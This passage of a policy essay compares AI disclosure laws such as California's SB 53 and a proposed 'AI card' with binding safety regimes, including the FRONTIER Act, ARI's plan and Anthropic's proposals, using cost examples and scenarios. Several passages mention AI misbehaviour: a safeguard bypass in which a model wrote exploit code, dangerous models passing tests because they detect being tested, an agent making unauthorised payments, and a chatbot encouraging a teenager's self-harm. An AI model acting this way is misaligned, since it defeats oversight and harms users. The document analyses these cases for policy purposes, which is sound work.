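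All of this could change, because the emissions ruling came at a preliminary stage, the judges may have to reconsider it, and the Supreme Court could take up the wider dispute. A legislature that wants its card to last should keep the figures separate from any predictions it requires, so that a court can strike down one part without the other.

### What it costs to comply

Perault's other main objection is the cost to startups, which he thinks would grow if states had different requirements. That could easily happen, since California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting incidents. He doesn't estimate any of these costs.

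The thresholds in SB 53 answer much of this objection. If compliance cost a developer as much as $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a safety framework. A developer with less revenue can still owe the basic report and have to report incidents, but only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. A startup that can afford it can probably afford a lawyer. (Cheaper chips will gradually weaken this argument, because a fixed computing threshold will catch smaller companies as the price of training falls.)

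Perault has a stronger case against AB 2013. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* lists exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence, but none for small companies. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. This weakens xAI's complaint about trade secrets, particularly as Bernal found that xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. But a company with ten employees might still find it hard to produce a summary.

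The main expense of an AI card would be running the tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which gives a rough idea of the scale, though ten rows of common tests could cost more. A size threshold would spare startups this expense, but it would also exempt any small developer that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, which is LawAI's concern. Exempting small developers from most of the card but requiring all of them to report serious incidents seems a reasonable compromise, because a company with no incidents would have little to report.

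### Whether transparency is a good place to start

ARI regards SB 53 as a good first step for one state but a poor model for a national law. It objects that the law lacks verification and lets a developer publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing. A company can also replace a promise with a weaker one. If a developer discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 does not require it to reduce the risk and gives the state no emergency powers to respond. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

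Most of the big American developers have weakened or dropped their pause pledges, which gives some support to the worry about promises. SB 53 makes such a change visible, but the change hurts the company only if customers or investors care about it.

ARI also thinks the law would become outdated at the federal level, because Congress may take years to update a definition. Even California has limited its flexibility. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. LawAI would let Cal OES add new types of incident by regulation.

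Someone who prefers disclosure to binding rules could accept about half of ARI's criticism. Independent checks and definitions that keep up with the technology would make published information more reliable without requiring developers to meet a set level of safety. Minimum standards and emergency powers would be binding rules, so ARI and supporters of disclosure disagree about those.

The best defence of starting with transparency is in the policy report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, where Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices, makes them show their evidence and arranges for others to check it. According to the Carnegie report, a legislature might begin this way because AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, while waiting for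 certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is supposed to produce the evidence that legislators need to write better rules later.

That is a good reason to pass a disclosure law, but SB 53 only partly serves that purpose. A law meant to gather evidence should have covered the Hugging Face attack. Legislators would also learn more if developers reported some of the same figures. When each company describes a different test, no one can tell which safeguards work best. An AI card would fit this strategy well, with its results going to the people who write the rules as well as to customers.

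The defence gives much less support to stopping at disclosure. ARI points out that the California report also says "transparency alone is insufficient". Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last US measure to govern advanced AI, and they expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its release.

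## How disclosure compares with binding safety rules

Binding rules can range from a minimum standard for safety documents to a government veto over every new model. The main American proposals of 2026 differ in who judges a developer's safety, what standard they apply, and whether anyone can stop a release.

### The main proposals

Anthropic alone has supported several versions. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

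Anthropic (2026) was less definite in the Advanced AI Framework it published that month. Under the framework, developers would test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could then look for listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It might respond with fines or a ban on releasing further models. A developer with complete reports and a clean evaluation would not need permission to release a model.

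The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is weaker still. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Anthropic says the draft represents its June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

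Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that a private body oversee frontier developers. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by the SEC. TechCentral, a South African technology site, reports that AI companies would fund the new body but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. This requirement is the clearest example of prior approval in any of these plans. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a proposal based on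 the same template.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report.

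Developers would not need approval before releasing a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final one after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

ARI, which considers SB 53 a poor model for a national law, published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It would set federal minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework. Government examiners would test models and inspect companies from the start, and private verifiers could share the work once enough good ones existed. The regulator could raise the minimum as developers showed that stronger safeguards were workable. Emergency orders would take effect at once but lapse after 72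 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

| Proposal | Who judges | Standard | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, then an agency | Listed violations | Agency or court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Self-certified evaluators | Imminent catastrophic risk | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | Common tests | The body, once passing is compulsory |
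| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| ARI | Government examiners | Rising federal minimum | Senior officials, then a court |

### How safe is safe enough

The FRONTIER Act is unusual in trying to define an acceptable risk. A developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $150 billion and it fails. No evaluator can reliably tell 1% from 3%. The developer knows most about both the benefits and the risks, but has a strong reason to be optimistic.

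The definition could also let developers skip worthwhile safeguards. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $200 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 3% to 2%. If that model's benefits were worth $10 billion, they would exceed its expected harm of $1.5 billion, so the developer would meet the definition without the safeguard. A better test would be whether a further safeguard prevents more harm than it costs.

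A developer that failed the test might face few consequences. It would have to answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier would give an opinion on the answer. The bill's fines for this part cover offences such as failing to hire a verifier or withholding information, but not rejecting the verifier's advice. Unless the risk was imminent, the developer's main punishment would be bad publicity. This part of the bill works rather like an audited AI card with an expert's verdict attached. The bill is stricter about safety frameworks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them, and a developer that broke its own framework could owe $1 million a day.

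All of this may change. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but control of Congress passes to the Democrats in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with a version that overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to it.

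### The restrictions of June 2026

The United States has already had something close to licensing, without published criteria. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls a few days after their launch. Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case it wrote code that could exploit a flaw. TechCentral reports that Anthropic disputed the severity of the bypass, arguing that less capable rival models could do the same.

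Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the halt began on 12 June and access returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls.

OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, doubts that this was voluntary, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration cleared a broad release in July. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

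Supporters of binding rules can point out that the government stopped a model within days, without waiting for customers to object. Opponents can point to the negotiation, which Anthropic said had no rules or protocol, so other developers could not learn from it what would make a model acceptable. They can add that the public couldn't tell whether the models were any safer when they returned, and that the suspension took a useful tool from defenders for 19 days, since defenders also want models to find flaws in code.

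The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls against any company that became inconvenient. The warning is reasonable because the same administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

An AI card might have helped to settle the dispute, because Anthropic's defence compared Fable 5 with other models. If every developer had published how long expert testers needed to get past its safeguards, officials could have checked whether Fable 5's were unusually weak. They would still have had to decide how weak was too weak, and developers can plan for that limit only if the government publishes it in advance.

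The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as export policy.

### Routes between disclosure and binding rules

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could produce useful audits, but customers could use them to compare developers only if the auditors checked the same things and the companies published the results.

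The film-style ratings proposed in ProMarket would be easier to read than an audit. But they would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad rating could decline to be rated and rely on customers not noticing the missing rating.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes giving developers a stronger reason to take part by protecting them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. To qualify, developers would volunteer for certification by private bodies under government authority. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a state version of this proposal.

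The earlier safeguard shows how the bargain could work. Without the safeguard, the developer expects to pay $300 million in damages, a fifth of the $1.5 billion in expected harm. Suppose the certifier insists on the safeguard and the certificate removes all of that liability. The developer spends $200 million on the safeguard but avoids the $300 million in damages and gains $60 million from customers and investors, so it ends up $160 million better off. It therefore volunteers for certification, and the chance of disaster falls to 2%.

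But if the disaster happens anyway, its victims get nothing from the developer. The bargain also fails if certifiers compete for business by demanding less, because the developer could then escape liability without adding any safeguard. Anthropic and ARI reject legal protection for developers that comply.

### Disclosure and binding rules on the same criteria

The table assumes that the law requires the AI card and that an independent body checks it, since a voluntary card without checks would do worse on most criteria.

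| Criterion | AI card | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the state needs | Which tests to require | Often also which results are good enough |
| Speed of revision | Fast if a standards body controls the card | Fast if an agency can change the rules |
| Capture by incumbents | Measures that flatter them | Rules or decisions that keep competitors out |
| Cost to entrants | Tests and audits | The same, plus safeguards and possible delay |
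| Cover for outsiders | As far as buyers, investors or courts care | As far as the law's definition of harm reaches |
| False reassurance | Good figures on the wrong measure | An official pass that people take as proof |
| Power to stop a release | None | Depends on who can act, and when |

The strongest argument for disclosure is that it requires less knowledge from lawmakers. A legislature can make developers publish a test result without deciding what result would be good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for depending on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. If Congress overrode state laws before these existed, neither the state laws nor the federal framework would protect the public.

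Binding rules don't always need a passing threshold, though. Anthropic's list of violations includes giving an evaluator too little time or access, which an official can check without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. ARI would base its minimum standards partly on safeguards that developers already use, so the regulator would not have to invent them all.

Disclosure also has feasibility problems. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that each may be a poor match for the harm legislators want to prevent. An AI card that measures the wrong thing costs less than a licence with the same flaw, but is no more useful to a buyer.

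### Speed, capture and cost

A card would be easier to revise than a regulation if a standards body could replace a row once developers had mastered the test. But if Congress wrote the ten rows into a statute, they could easily remain there after they had stopped being useful.

The binding proposals vary just as much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its rules for safety frameworks every year, but it could only raise the computing threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. ARI's regulator could change the threshold and add new kinds of risk, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Hashim thinks the rigidity of Anthropic's draft is indefensible because the company itself expects such rapid progress. An agency with wide discretion can keep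 up with the technology more easily, but it can also surprise a developer, as the Commerce Department did in June.

Critics of licensing often worry that the largest companies will write the rules. Anthropic has drafted a bill for its own industry, and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI quickly backed the body Hassabis proposed, which the industry would fund. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while governments only appear to act.

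Large developers would lobby over an AI card too, and they would most easily agree on rows where they all do well. But a captured card only misleads buyers, while a captured licensing body can also keep a competitor out of the market. Political favouritism would also do less harm under disclosure, because an official who can only demand figures has much less power over a company than one who can delay its product.

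Governments can help protect evaluators from the companies they judge. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. ARI wants developers to pay private verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls. Bullock thinks the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's October draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

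The biggest risk for new entrants is delay. A startup that spends $300 million a year on staff and computing would spend about $25 million during a 30-day review, far more than a basic audit would cost. That expense would be smaller if the review ran alongside the developer's own tests. Most of these plans also weaken the objection about cost by exempting small companies. Hassabis would exempt startups, ARI would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would examine only a few very large companies.

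### Outsiders and false reassurance

A binding rule can make a developer pay for a safeguard even when customers and investors don't care about the people it protects. In the earlier example, disclosure and the courts did not make the safeguard worth buying, but a regulator could require it. This is the best argument for binding rules, and it would still hold if the card were better.

A real regulator would not know the exact costs and benefits, and might demand a $600 million safeguard that prevents $500 million of harm. It might also lack power over the harm in question. Most of the 2026 proposals focus on catastrophes, but the breach of the Australian Medicare portal killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act would probably require a confidential report if the breach counted as a loss of control, but the Secretary of Commerce could not have suspended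 the model without an imminent catastrophic risk.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a similar gap in a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not cover that breach because it excludes incidents during structured tests and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

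False reassurance is a problem for both approaches. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and an official test catches 90% of them without failing any safe ones. Five dangerous models pass, or about one in 190 approved models. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models because they detect that they are being tested, about one in 39 approved models is dangerous.

The same test on an AI card would miss the same models. However, readers have to judge a card's score themselves, whereas they may take fewer precautions if they know an expert has already given approval. Legal immunity would make this worse. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would have less to lose. ARI would allow some legal protection while the government examined the same risks, then reduce it as the public began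 to depend on the verifiers.

### An unreliable business agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and the agent sometimes makes unauthorised payments. One developer's agent does this in 3 of every 1,000 tasks, and another's does it in 0.5. If the company runs 10,000 tasks a month and each mistake costs $500 to fix, the worse agent costs the company $12,500 more a month.

Here, a buyer can use an AI card to act on their own initiative before anything goes wrong. The buyer bears the losses from an agent's mistakes, can understand the figure on the card and can choose the other agent. If the card was false, the buyer could complain to the FTC or sue.

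Proposals aimed at catastrophes would do nothing about AI agents' mistakes, because the losses are far too small. A licensing agency could in theory set one maximum error rate for every agent. Disclosure suits this harm better, because a company that uses an agent to sort emails can tolerate more mistakes than a company that uses one to pay bills.

### A chatbot that harms a teenager

Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed 15-year-old boy to hurt himself. The specimen card has no row for this risk, but it could report the share of simulated conversations with distressed teenagers in which the chatbot gives a harmful answer. A school might use that figure to choose a chatbot, but the figure might not help the boy, who probably chose his own.

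The frontier proposals would not help him much either. The FRONTIER Act counts only catastrophes that arise from a single incident, so 500 separate tragedies in a year would not qualify. ARI lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but its main concern there is large-scale influence operations.

A state could act before a child is hurt and require chatbots to recognise signs of self-harm and respond safely. The FRONTIER Act would expressly leave state legislatures free to pass such a rule, but they would have to take the initiative. Without a rule, a parent or attorney general would have to sue after a child was hurt, as eight states did in October over ChatGPT. Published test results could still help a legislature set the standard and help parents prove their case.

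### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a new model could give a small group of terrorists enough help to make a biological weapon. An accurate disclosure would report the model's high score on weapons tasks and its weak safeguards. Few customers would leave, because leaving would not protect them from an attack.

| Instrument | When it could act | Who would have to start |
|---|---|---|
| AI card alone | After buyers or investors react | People with little reason to act |
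| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Up to 30 days before release | The developer |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | Before release | The standards body |
| ARI | During development, or at once in an emergency | Government examiners |
| FRONTIER Act | After a finding of imminent risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | After a judge's order | The Commerce Department |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could issue a provisional order without notice. But the verifier might find the risk late, because regular reports could be six months apart and the bill doesn't require a verifier to examine each model before release.

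Officials might also struggle to show that the risk is imminent. If a model raised the chance of a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm could be enormous even if nobody knew of a plot. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a cautious Secretary might decide this risk was neither. The verifier could still find the risk unacceptable, but the developer could reject the verifier's advice without being fined.

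ARI's plan would require developers to state in advance, in their safety frameworks, when they would stop developing or releasing a model. Examiners could then object because a model had crossed a published limit, without having to show that an attack was close. This seems better suited to a danger that builds slowly, if the tests can detect it.

Timing matters most if the developer publishes the model's weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model, including open models and those from other countries. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel a Chinese developer to submit its models. A ban on offering a model in the United States would not stop a terrorist from downloading it elsewhere.
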